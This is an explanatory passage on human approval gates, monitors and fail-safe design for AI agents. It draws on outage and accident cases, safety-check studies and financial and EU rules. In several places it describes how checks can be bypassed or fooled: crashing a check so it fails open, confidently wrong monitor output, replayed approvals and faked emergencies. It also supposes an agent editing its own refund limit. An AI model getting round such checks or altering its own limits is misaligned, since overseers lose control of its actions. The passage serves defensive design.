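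When requests arrive at 11.5 an hour, adding a second reviewer who shares the queue cuts the average wait from two hours to about six and a half minutes. If both reviewers have to approve every refund, however, each still receives 11.5 requests an hour, and the wait is no shorter. A single reviewer can also cut the average wait to 17 minutes by reading less and spending four minutes on each request instead of five. A manager who looks only at waiting times would count that as an improvement and miss that requests are being reviewed less thoroughly.

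### Several agents with one person to ask

Some questions don't need to reach the reviewer because the answer is already in the company's files. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person who can answer their questions. Each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase. In each period, it can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also submit a question, keep searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The person is available in each period with probability $a$ and answers at most one question.

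Let $p$ be the chance that the records contain the answer, and $\alpha$ the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the chance is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 14% for the third. The aim is to minimise the total expected loss from delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

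An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask a person sooner, because the person can answer while the agent works. In one example, adding one unit of work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, but asking early is still the best policy. A low number of questions is therefore not a reliable sign that agents are using people's time well.

No score calculated from one task alone can always identify which question the person should answer first. Suppose task A is urgent and a search of the records will probably answer its question, while task B is less urgent and a search probably won't. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. But if there is also a third task, C, that only the person can settle, she should answer B first, because the search for A will probably succeed in the meantime and leave her free for C.

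The paper's method calculates the exact cost of each task alone and of each pair sharing the person. The difference is the extra cost of sharing the person's attention, and the method adds up these extra costs to estimate the cost of a larger group. If two tasks both need the person and have no other work left, the extra cost is the smaller of their delay costs per period, divided by $a$, the fraction of time the person is available. For example, if the delay costs are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the extra cost is 2.

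In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the method's average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. Its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task, but only 1.1% lower than that of the same calculation without the attention prices. In simulations of larger groups, this last difference grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48, so coordination helps mainly when many agents compete for one person's attention.

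Wang and colleagues also had GPT-6.1 Sol agents choose suppliers under each policy. When searching was expensive, the attention prices saved 11.2% on average if the person was available a quarter of the time, and nothing if the person was always available. The study used only ten groups of tasks per setting, and the savings varied widely between groups.

These experiments used a script in place of a person. It never tired and always answered correctly, so the results don't cover fatigue. A manager's approval is also a special case, because agents can't get it by searching. In the model, once the agents have finished their other work, the manager answers the most urgent request first. The agents can help her mainly by answering their other questions themselves.

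### The San Francisco power cut

The queue formula assumes that requests arrive independently, but a single event can trigger many at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. The outage caused a spike in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed answers and added to congestion.

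Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a more exact account. Lights began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. A car that has asked for confirmation waits until someone answers, so some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

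The company confirms that simultaneous requests delayed its vehicles. It doesn't say how many cars this affected or how long they waited for an answer. Its 829 cars in the area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more between noon and 11 p.m., but those stops include some with other causes, such as traffic jams.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, though the filing doesn't give the reason the car had stopped. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that, at a later hearing, Waymo blamed the slow hotline answers on the surge in requests too. The same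 overload had therefore affected both the help for the cars and the line for reporting a stuck one.

Waymo had introduced the confirmations early in its deployment, and says they worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. A Waymo manager told ABC7 News (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026) that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote staff about traffic lights that are out. One decision about the region can therefore replace hundreds of decisions about individual intersections.

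The refund company could prepare for a surge in the same way. If a courier loses 400 parcels, reviewing the refunds individually would take one person more than 33 hours. An authorized manager could instead approve a temporary written rule for that shipment, with a list of orders, a maximum amount and an end date. The check would still verify each customer's identity. This works only when the cases are alike. The manager also has to adopt the rule deliberately, because nobody may skip the approvals just because the queue is long.

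### Approving without reading

Anthropic reported in a 2026 engineering post that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. It called the underlying problem approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. Users could avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, which takes work to configure, or by switching the prompts off, which leaves no protection. The company automated part of the decision to give users an option between these two. By August 2026 the reported approval rate was 97%, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

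Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate, since a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests if one in a hundred is dangerous. Measuring how well people review requires showing them requests that are known to be bad. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task, swapping the text of one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

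Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and the result favours the change it wanted to make. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer on a live system. The study also doesn't show that a manager who handles ten refunds an hour would miss 86% of the bad ones, because her work differs from clicking through dozens of commands. The fall over the session is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

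Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and reaches a broader conclusion, that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies ask of them. Green argues that the requirement then makes flawed systems look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. He wants agencies to show, before adopting a system, that it suits the task and that there is evidence the proposed oversight works. For the refund company, this means a manager's approval doesn't justify deploying an agent that often proposes wrong refunds.

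The company can improve the review and measure it. The argument doesn't show that the company should drop the approval, since an unread request that nobody relies on is no worse than no request.

The easiest improvement is to send the manager fewer requests. The check can return refunds with missing proof of identity before she sees them, and if that reduces her load from 10 to 8 an hour, the average time to a decision falls from 30 minutes to 15. People may also judge larger questions more carefully. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, though they may have disliked some of those plans for reasons unrelated to safety. The agent's own confidence is a poor basis for deciding which requests can skip review. One example policy in the CHAP paper lets a case skip review if the agent reports confidence of 0.85 or more, unless someone has marked the task as highly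 critical. Under that policy, all refunds above 500 euros would need that mark to ensure they are reviewed.

A second reviewer helps only by catching mistakes that the first one misses. In Anthropic's experiment, human testers caught 15% of the commands that the reviewing model blocked (137 of 937), but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). Adding human review would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Two managers who read the same summary may also miss the same mistakes, so it is better to have one examine the evidence of damage and the other the receiving account.

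The company can measure whether any of this works by planting refund requests with a known fault, such as an account that belongs to someone else, and blocking payment if a reviewer approves one. The tests have to look real, or reviewers will learn to spot them. If the manager catches 40 of 50, her true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. At one test every two hours, those 50 tests take 100 working hours. They also raise her load from 10 to 10.5 requests an hour, which increases the average time to a decision from 30 minutes to 40 unless the company removes some other requests.

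## When the check fails or stopping is itself dangerous

Suppose the program that checks refunds crashes with 40 large refunds waiting. If it fails closed, none of them goes out until someone repairs the program. If it fails open, all 40 go out, including any that no manager approved. The company should choose between the two in advance, because otherwise whoever writes the error handling will make the choice, perhaps without noticing.

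For refunds, failing closed is nearly always right. A customer who waits two hours for 800 euros is annoyed, but the company can still pay her, whereas it may never recover money it sent to an intruder. If failing open lets people switch off the check by crashing it, many of the refunds requested during a crash may come from whoever caused it. The average loss from paying without the check could then exceed the 8 euros per refund expected on an ordinary day, when only one large refund in a hundred is wrong.

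### Crashes, timeouts and unreadable answers

A check can also fail without crashing, by answering too late or by returning something the software can't interpret. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a filter that uses a language model to look for passwords, personal data and confidential material in what developers type, before the text reaches a coding agent. The filter blocks the prompt if the model takes longer than 10 seconds, the connection fails, the answer isn't in the required format, or the program doesn't recognise the decision. It does this because a missed secret can't be recovered, while a wrong block only inconveniences a developer. The filter checks prompts, not actions, but its error rules would suit a refund check equally well.

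In a test of PolicyGuard on 927 prompts, about 10% of the model's answers weren't in the required format. Under the stated rule, the program should have blocked those prompts, but a fallback routine extracted a decision from the malformed text instead. Blocking them all would have raised the share of harmless prompts wrongly blocked from 3.0% to roughly 13%, if malformed answers were equally common for harmless and sensitive prompts. Still, a program that guesses what a malformed answer meant isn't strictly failing closed. It could ask the model again and block the prompt if the second answer is also malformed. There would usually be time for this, because 95% of answers arrived within 2.4 seconds.

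*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gateway built into the core of an experimental operating system. It checks tool calls that agents make through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. One of its six layers uses a language model to judge whether the call is dangerous. If that model isn't loaded, runs out of working memory or locks up, the gateway denies every tool call on the system, even a request to read a harmless file, until the model recovers.

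The gateway could instead skip the broken layer and rely on the other five, but it would lose much of its protection, judging by Son's tests. On 101 tool calls that Son wrote and labelled, the full gateway let through 7 of the 37 dangerous ones. Without the model, it let through 27. The test set is small and comes from the system's own developer, but the difference is large. Failing closed also affects only what passes through the gateway. Son lists six system calls, for storing data and exchanging messages, that don't yet pass through it, and these would presumably keep working during an outage.

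Neither design can detect a check that runs normally but gives a wrong answer, which Son calls "garbage-but-confident" output. The gateway's fail-closed rule doesn't help, because the answer looks valid, but the gateway also calibrates the model at start-up and applies fixed rules after the model's verdict. PolicyGuard let through 13 of 368 sensitive prompts even though it treats every error as a reason to block. To look for such faults, a company can regularly send the check a refund request that it should reject. If the check accepts the request, the company can stop all large refunds.

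Restarting the check can also make a used authorisation valid again if old records are restored (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026, in *AuthGuard-R*, a design for robots). If the refund company restores last night's database, an approval that the agent used this morning looks unused, and the 800 euros can be paid twice. The paper suggests storage that survives a crash, a counter that can only increase, or a copy of the current state on a separate trusted machine.

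### When doing nothing does harm

Blocking a refund leaves the money where it was, but blocking a command to a moving machine can put people in danger. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres every second, even if a check blocks its next steering command. A robot arm that freezes may keep pressing on whoever it is touching. Software can have the same problem, for example when a broken check stops an agent from cancelling a fraudulent payment. A company therefore has to choose between failing open and failing closed for each kind of action, based on what happens if the action doesn't take place.

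For many machines, neither choice is good enough, and the designers need a safe state, a condition that the system can enter and remain in with acceptably low risk. In its safe state, the refund system makes no payments, saves all requests and tells customers about the delay. The equivalent in automated driving is called a minimal risk condition. SAE International, the engineering society whose definitions the car industry uses, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The car may stop in its lane or pull over first.

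Stopping can also cause harm, as when Waymo's cars stalled during the San Francisco power cut. A car has to choose where and how to stop, which requires a correct picture of its surroundings.

The Simplex architecture addresses a related problem, that the best-performing controller is often too complex to verify. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) credits Simplex with pioneering the use of a thoroughly verified controller to override a better-performing but less verified one. The complex controller normally runs the machine. A small decision program monitors the machine's state and hands control to the simple, verified controller before the machine reaches a state where that controller could no longer keep it safe.

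For example, suppose a language model plans the movements of a delivery robot, and the simple controller can only brake. Let $d$ be the distance to the nearest person, $v$ the highest speed the robot can reach before the next decision, $T$ the time until that decision, and $a$ the braking rate. The complex controller may continue only if

$$d \ge vT + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The first term is how far the robot may travel before the next decision, and the second is its braking distance. At 1.5 metres per second, with a decision every 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the limit is about 1.43 metres. If a person is 1.4 metres away, the robot has to brake now. If it waits for the next decision, it will have 1.1 metres left and need 1.125 metres to stop.

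The robot's safety then depends on the decision program, the brakes and the measurement of $d$ rather than on the language model, so nobody has to verify the model. If the sensors measure 3 metres when the person is 1 metre away, the simple controller takes over too late.

### A few actions that stay available

AuthGuard-R combines failing closed with a short list of exceptions. It is designed for robots that follow plans from a language model, such as one that carries medicine to a nurses' station. An operator signs a mission that names the robot, the package, the destination and the deadline. One gate tests each action against the mission, another tests whether it is physically safe, and the robot acts only if the action passes both. If the signature is invalid, the robot's state data is out of date, or the gate's software raises an error, the gate rejects the action and the delivery stops.

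A separate policy authorises a small set of emergency actions in advance, each under narrow conditions. Chepuri and Srivastava's examples are stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. They also insist that the robot never follow the model's plan unchecked just because the gate has crashed.

The emergency actions need different amounts of information. A robot can ask for help while knowing almost nothing about its surroundings, but to return to a safe position it must know where it is and whether the way is clear. A required condition is easy to leave out of a policy. In an early test, the researchers meant the robot to return to its base only when a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but the policy didn't include that condition, so the gate approved the return without that report. After they added the condition, the gate rejected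 the same action.

An attacker may also fake an emergency. Chepuri and Srivastava list false warnings that keep a robot standing still as one of the attacks to consider. In 240 trials, two language models proposed 109 actions outside the mission, and the gate rejected all of them. These trials didn't test the emergency actions, and the researchers haven't yet run the system on a robot or in a full simulator.

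### Violations after the action has started

A physical action can become unsafe after a check has approved it, for instance when someone walks into the robot's path. Qin and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm on a mobile base. Their system checks each action before it starts, monitors it while it runs, and can pause it, stop it or hand over to a person.

In 1,000 trials, the system stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began. But it missed 38.7% of violations that arose during an action, and the robot continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases. It detected a person coming too close only 24.8% of the time. Two comparison systems that checked actions only beforehand stopped the same share of unauthorised actions but caught none of the later violations because they had no monitor.

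The 38.7% miss rate is weak evidence of how often real sensors would miss a violation, because the researchers set the monitor's chance of detecting one. They set it at 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% depending on the environment, an average of 60%, and the system detected 61.3% of violations. The low figure for people also comes mainly from the design, because the monitor responded to people nearby in only one of the four environments. At the highest sensitivity, the system detected 96.4% of violations, but Qin and colleagues warn that higher sensitivity also causes more false alarms, which can interrupt a robot needlessly.

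Returning to an earlier safe state succeeded in only 53.3% of attempts, partly because some actions can't be reversed. A robot that has dropped a glass can't restore it by moving its arm back.

### The Cruise accident of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

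Cruise officially reported the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). Cruise said its collision software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was, which could increase the risk of injury. According to an NHTSA investigation document, Cruise explained that this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. The recall covered 950 vehicles.

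Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software made the wrong choice because it mistook a frontal impact for a side collision (Carrier Management, 2024). The car moved on when it could have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Most of the woman's body was out of its laser sensor's view. According to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024), a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. These findings come from Cruise's own contractor, but they are consistent with the recall report and unfavourable to the company.

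Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side collision because it clears the road. Here the car pulled over based on a wrong reading of the situation. It had just hit something it could no longer locate, so it had no good basis for treating the way as clear. A Simplex design might not have prevented this, because a simple controller that relied on the same reading could also have pulled over.

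A fallback that moves a vehicle is a consequential action, so it needs its own mandatory conditions. If the system can't confirm them, it should choose the fallback that depends least on the missing information, which in this case was to stay still. The refund company has a similar problem if its software responds to a crash by reversing the last ten payments, since some of those customers were probably entitled to the money.

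Regulators didn't get the full facts at first either. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one reason the DMV gave was that the company hadn't disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. Electrek reports that more than 100 Cruise employees knew the full extent of the incident before the company met officials.

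### Overrides

Sometimes a company has good reason to allow an action that a properly working check blocks. If the identity service is closed for two days of repairs, a manager could confirm a customer's identity by phoning her on the number in her file. An override lets the company allow the blocked action as an authorised, recorded exception. If a law imposes the condition, the company can make an exception only if the law allows one.

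As with ordinary approvals, the person who wants the action shouldn't be able to grant the override alone. Chepuri and Srivastava make the number of approvals depend on a risk score $\rho$, based on things like the type of action, its location and the force involved:

$$\text{approvals} = \begin{cases} 1 & \rho < \tau_1 \\ 2 & \tau_1 \le \rho < \tau_2 \\ t & \rho \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

The organisation sets the limits $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ and the number $t$. Ordinary movement might need one approval, entering a restricted area might need two, and disabling a safety device might need $t$ approvals from a larger group. The language model can't lower the score by describing the action differently, because the software assigns each action to a fixed type. An approval to enter one room doesn't cover another, and it expires quickly.

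The process industry has managed such exceptions for decades. A chemical plant may have a sensor that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. Technicians sometimes have to bypass the sensor to test or repair it while the plant is running. IEC 61511, the international standard for these safety systems, lets production continue during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. Operators must know what to do before and during the bypass and before removing it, and how long it may last. Every bypass must be authorised, logged, and displayed in the control room. The table gives an invented example and the equivalent for refunds.

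| | Pressure sensor | Identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | A technician is recalibrating the sensor | The identity service is closed for repairs |
| Substitute | An operator watches a second gauge and can close the valve by hand | A manager phones the customer on the number in her file |
| Limits | Four hours, at reduced pressure | Until 6 p.m., at most 1,000 euros per refund |
| Display | A warning light in the control room | A notice on every manager's screen |
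| Return to normal | The technician reconnects the sensor and tests that the valve closes | Staff restore the check and test that it blocks an unverified refund |

The substitute protection is the part that companies outside the process industry are most likely to leave out. Without it, an override leaves only a record that the original protection was removed.

Overrides become routine when the check is a nuisance. If the pressure sensor raises a false alarm twice a week, operators have a reason to leave it bypassed, and every week without an incident makes the next extension seem safer. An override that stays open for a year has in effect changed the rule without anyone deciding to change it, so overrides should end automatically unless someone renews them with a fresh reason. The company should also track how many overrides are open, how old they are and how often managers renew them. Thirty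 overrides a month for customers with hyphenated surnames would mean the identity check is faulty and needs repair.

The log has to be hard to alter. In AuthGuard-R, each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so if someone changes an old entry, the fingerprint no longer matches. Someone could still delete or replace the whole log, so the system periodically signs the latest fingerprint or stores it with a separate service. Entries written since the fingerprint was last signed or stored could still disappear unnoticed. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest signing or storing it after every privileged action in high-risk settings, which would include every override.

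### Whether checking everything makes systems fragile

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that sending every decision an agent makes through a central control system makes the system fragile instead of safe. Delays add up over many steps, false alarms block harmless work, and all agents stop if the control system fails. Teams that find the controls too slow quietly bypass them.

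The article offers no data, but parts of its argument are sound. If a refund needs five components that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all five are working at once $0.999^5 = 99.5\%$ of the time. That means about 3.6 hours of downtime a month, compared with 0.7 for a single component. Son's gateway can evaluate only about 2.8 tool calls per second, because its model handles one at a time. The article's prediction that people will avoid slow controls is consistent with how often Claude Code users switch off the permission prompts.

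The article proposes fast paths, on which agents act without waiting for approval. These would cover retrieving data from approved sources, using tools within narrow permissions, and reasoning steps that can be reversed. The organisation would authorise these paths in advance, monitor them continuously and be able to withdraw them. Agents would still have to wait for approval before they affect outside systems or users, retrieve sensitive data, move from advising to acting, or use tools in unfamiliar ways. An 800-euro refund would need approval because it affects a customer and a bank.

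The proposal therefore conflicts with complete mediation less than it appears to. A tool stays within narrow permissions only if some component checks each call against them. Without that check, calls on the fast path would bypass mediation.

That comparison can be very quick. In Son's gateway, the fixed rules and the log entry take 11.3 millionths of a second in total, while the language model takes about 30,000 times as long. AuthGuard-R can verify a mission's signature once and still test every action. If the mission has $\ell$ actions, the average cost per action is

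$$\bar{T} = \frac{C_{\text{sig}} + C_H}{\ell} + \sum_j C_j + C_{\text{log}}$$

where $C_{\text{sig}}$ and $C_H$ are the costs of verifying the signature and computing the fingerprint it covers, $C_j$ is the cost of testing condition $j$, and $C_{\text{log}}$ is the cost of the log entry. The first term shrinks as the mission gets longer, but the system still tests every condition each time. Most of the delay comes from asking a model or a person, which complete mediation doesn't require for every action.

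The article's conditions for fast paths need two additions. One is an expiry time, because a control system that has crashed can't withdraw a permission. The other is a limit on total use. Suppose the company has ten local checks and lets each approve small refunds, up to 500 euros in total, before it has to contact the central system again. If the central system fails, at most 5,000 euros can be refunded, however many refunds the agents request.

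## What laws and official standards require

A law can require a company to have a control, or it can also require the company to prevent anyone or anything from bypassing it. A refund company that checks every bank payment but not the vouchers it issues would meet only the weaker requirement. For each law or standard, it helps to ask which action it governs, whether a condition must be met first, what must happen if it isn't, and whether the law covers other ways to produce the same effect. Most official texts on AI contain little about those other ways. The clearest model of the stronger requirement is a US rule for stockbrokers.

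### Ending unchecked access to the market

US stock exchanges accept orders only from their members, which by law must be registered brokers. A hedge fund therefore trades under a broker's identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for every order that carries it. Before 2011, some brokers let customers send orders under that identifier straight to an exchange, without passing through the broker's systems. When nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange, the industry called this "unfiltered" or "naked" access.

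The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, ended the practice with Rule 15c3-5. According to the release that adopted the rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), a broker offering naked access might not know what customers were trading under its identifier and had no way to control it. Some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls. In an example from the release, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at 20 dollars. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth 720 million dollars.

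The text of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls that are reasonably designed to:

- reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- reject orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates
- prevent the entry of orders that don't meet the legal conditions for entry, or that the customer may not place
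- keep unauthorised people off the trading systems
- report every completed trade immediately to the staff who watch for violations

A broker can keep an order from reaching the exchange only by checking it first, so the SEC concluded that the limits must be automated and must apply before the order is sent. The rule also covers the broker's own trading, although some commenters thought only unfiltered access was risky enough to need it.

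During the consultation, one commenter proposed counting only completed trades towards the credit limit. The SEC disagreed, because a fast program can build up a large exposure in orders that are still open. It did let brokers discount open orders based on how likely they are to go through, provided they keep checking the model that estimates this likelihood. The refund company faces the same choice when it adds up a customer's refunds. If it counts only payments that the bank has confirmed, an agent could request ten refunds before the first one shows up in the total.

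The credit limit also has to hold across all exchanges together. If a customer is allowed 1 million dollars of exposure and trades on five exchanges, the broker can set a limit of 200,000 dollars on each. It can't raise one of these limits just because the customer has used little of the others. This leaves some of the customer's credit unused, but it keeps the total within the limit without the five checks having to communicate.

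### Who may adjust the limits

Rule 15c3-5 requires the broker to keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". The SEC explains that a broker may buy its software from another company and have an outside firm maintain it, as long as that firm is independent of the customer whose orders the software checks. But only the broker's own staff may change the settings, for example by raising a customer's limit during the day. The SEC's reason was that a customer who controlled the checks "would be policing itself". The refund company would have the same problem if its agent could edit its own 500-euro limit, or if a sales team could raise the limit for its own customers.

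Some commenters wanted the exchanges to run the checks, since they already receive every order placed on them. The SEC agreed that such checks can be useful and may form part of a broker's controls, but it left the responsibility with the broker, which carries the financial risk. An exchange would also have trouble enforcing a customer's total limit, because it has no record of orders the customer sends elsewhere.

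The first draft of the rule would have let some orders reach the market without passing any check under the rule. These orders came through alternative trading systems, which match orders outside the exchanges and can admit customers who aren't brokers. None of the nine commenters who addressed the problem wanted to leave these orders out. The SEC widened its definition of market access so that the broker running such a system has to check them. A regulator closes an alternate path by identifying who can still get the same result without meeting the condition, and giving someone on that route the duty to check.

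There are exceptions. When an exchange forwards an order to another exchange that has a better price, the broker that carries it can skip most of the checks, because the order has just passed through another broker's controls. It still has to reject erroneous and duplicate orders. After a thorough review, a broker can also use a written contract to hand certain controls to another registered broker that knows the end customer better. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations, it can hand over only regulatory controls, such as making sure that the customer is allowed to trade a particular share, and not the credit limits. It remains responsible for the controls it hands over. The SEC can also exempt a broker by order if it finds this to be in the public interest.

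The phrase "reasonably designed" gives brokers some discretion. A broker for small investors may need different limits from one that serves high-speed traders, and a bad order that gets through doesn't by itself prove a violation. The rule doesn't specify what a broker must do when the check stops working, though a duty to prevent the entry of bad orders is hard to reconcile with letting all orders through.

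### Knight Capital

About a year after Rule 15c3-5 began to apply, Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading. The SEC describes the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). No court tested this account, because Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, but it is unusually detailed and Knight agreed to its publication as part of the order.

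Knight's router, called SMARS, received customers' orders from the firm's other systems and split them into smaller ones, which it sent to the market. In late July 2012, a technician installing new software missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. When Power Peg was in use, it stopped sending small orders once they added up to the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the code that kept this count and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

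On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server with the switch on. The server sent small orders in rapid succession without detecting that the customers' orders were already complete. Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left it with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 of the stocks and short positions (shares sold that it didn't own) of about $3.15 billion in the other 74.

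Knight's customer interface, its order management system and its system for filling orders internally all had controls against erroneous orders. But these ran before the orders reached SMARS, and the 212 orders that passed them were genuine. SMARS then created millions of erroneous orders, after the last adequate check. It is as if the refund company's check approved 212 refunds and the program that passes them to the bank then paid each one thousands of times. The SEC found that Knight needed a control immediately before orders entered the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those that had gone in. SMARS had one price limit of its own, but it didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included these 212.

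The limits that might have caught the problem later weren't linked to the sending of orders. The surplus trades went into an internal account with a limit of $2 million. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic stop at that limit would have acted almost at once. Knight's main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them by heart, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the large positions soon after the market opened, but the record of trades they were looking at couldn't stop further orders.

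From about 8 a.m., an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. After trading began, the technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then started to send erroneous orders too.

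The SEC faulted Knight for giving its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting SMARS would have interrupted 1% or more of trading in US-listed shares, which may explain why a technician would hesitate to do it without instructions. But Knight could have sent delayed orders later, whereas it couldn't take back trades it had already made with other investors.

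Knight believed that it complied with the rule. Before the rule took effect, its compliance department had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The department started from those controls rather than from the ways an order could reach the market, and it didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, a different system had lost Knight nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data. The firm fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could also send bad orders.

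Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. The firm also had to hire an independent consultant to examine, among other things, whether its limits were linked automatically to the entry of orders. The case shows that a firm can be legally required to make a check unavoidable, review its controls and have its chief executive certify them each year, and still have no check at the last point before orders reach the market, though one case can't show how well the rule works in general.

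### The EU AI Act

Many of the EU AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that identify people remotely or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. A shop's refund agent probably isn't one. These duties don't apply yet. After a postponement in 2026, the human oversight requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The site's *Article 26* gives the same dates for the duties of deployers, the organisations that use such systems.

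The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The people assigned to oversight must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". A cancel function that lets a payment go through after someone has used it, as happened in tests of several agent frameworks, would be hard to reconcile with this wording.

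Article 14 requires that people be able to step in, but it generally doesn't require the system to wait for their approval. A high-risk system can act thousands of times without anyone's approval, provided someone could have intervened. Oversight measures also have to be "appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how quickly a stop must work.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. For this use, the measures must ensure that the deployer takes no action or decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The Act makes this condition mandatory, but it doesn't require software to block the next step until those confirmations exist. The developer can leave the measures to the deployer, which might rely on a written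 procedure that an employee could skip.

The two people also don't have to be very independent. They may include the person operating the system, according to Recital 73, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The two-person requirement also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

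The European Commission's *Article 15* allows developers to make a system robust against internal faults through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Neither redundancy nor fail-safe plans are mandatory, so a developer can choose another method. Recital 75, in a copy published by the data protection firm DATUREX, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when anomalies occur or when it leaves set boundaries. Article 15 also requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter how a system behaves. This requirement covers an outsider who tampers with a refund limit, but it less obviously covers an agent that edits its own settings file.

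Article 26 contains several duties to stop. Deployers must tell the parties concerned about a risk and suspend use of the system, according to another law firm's guide, Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024). That duty applies once trouble has become apparent, but another applies beforehand. A public authority must not use a high-risk system that it finds isn't in the EU's database, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. This condition is easy to test, but it determines only whether the authority may use the system at all, and doesn't limit individual actions once the system is registered. Article 26 also requires a deployer to immediately stop using remote biometric identification on recorded material if the authorisation it requested for that use is rejected.

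### US federal agencies

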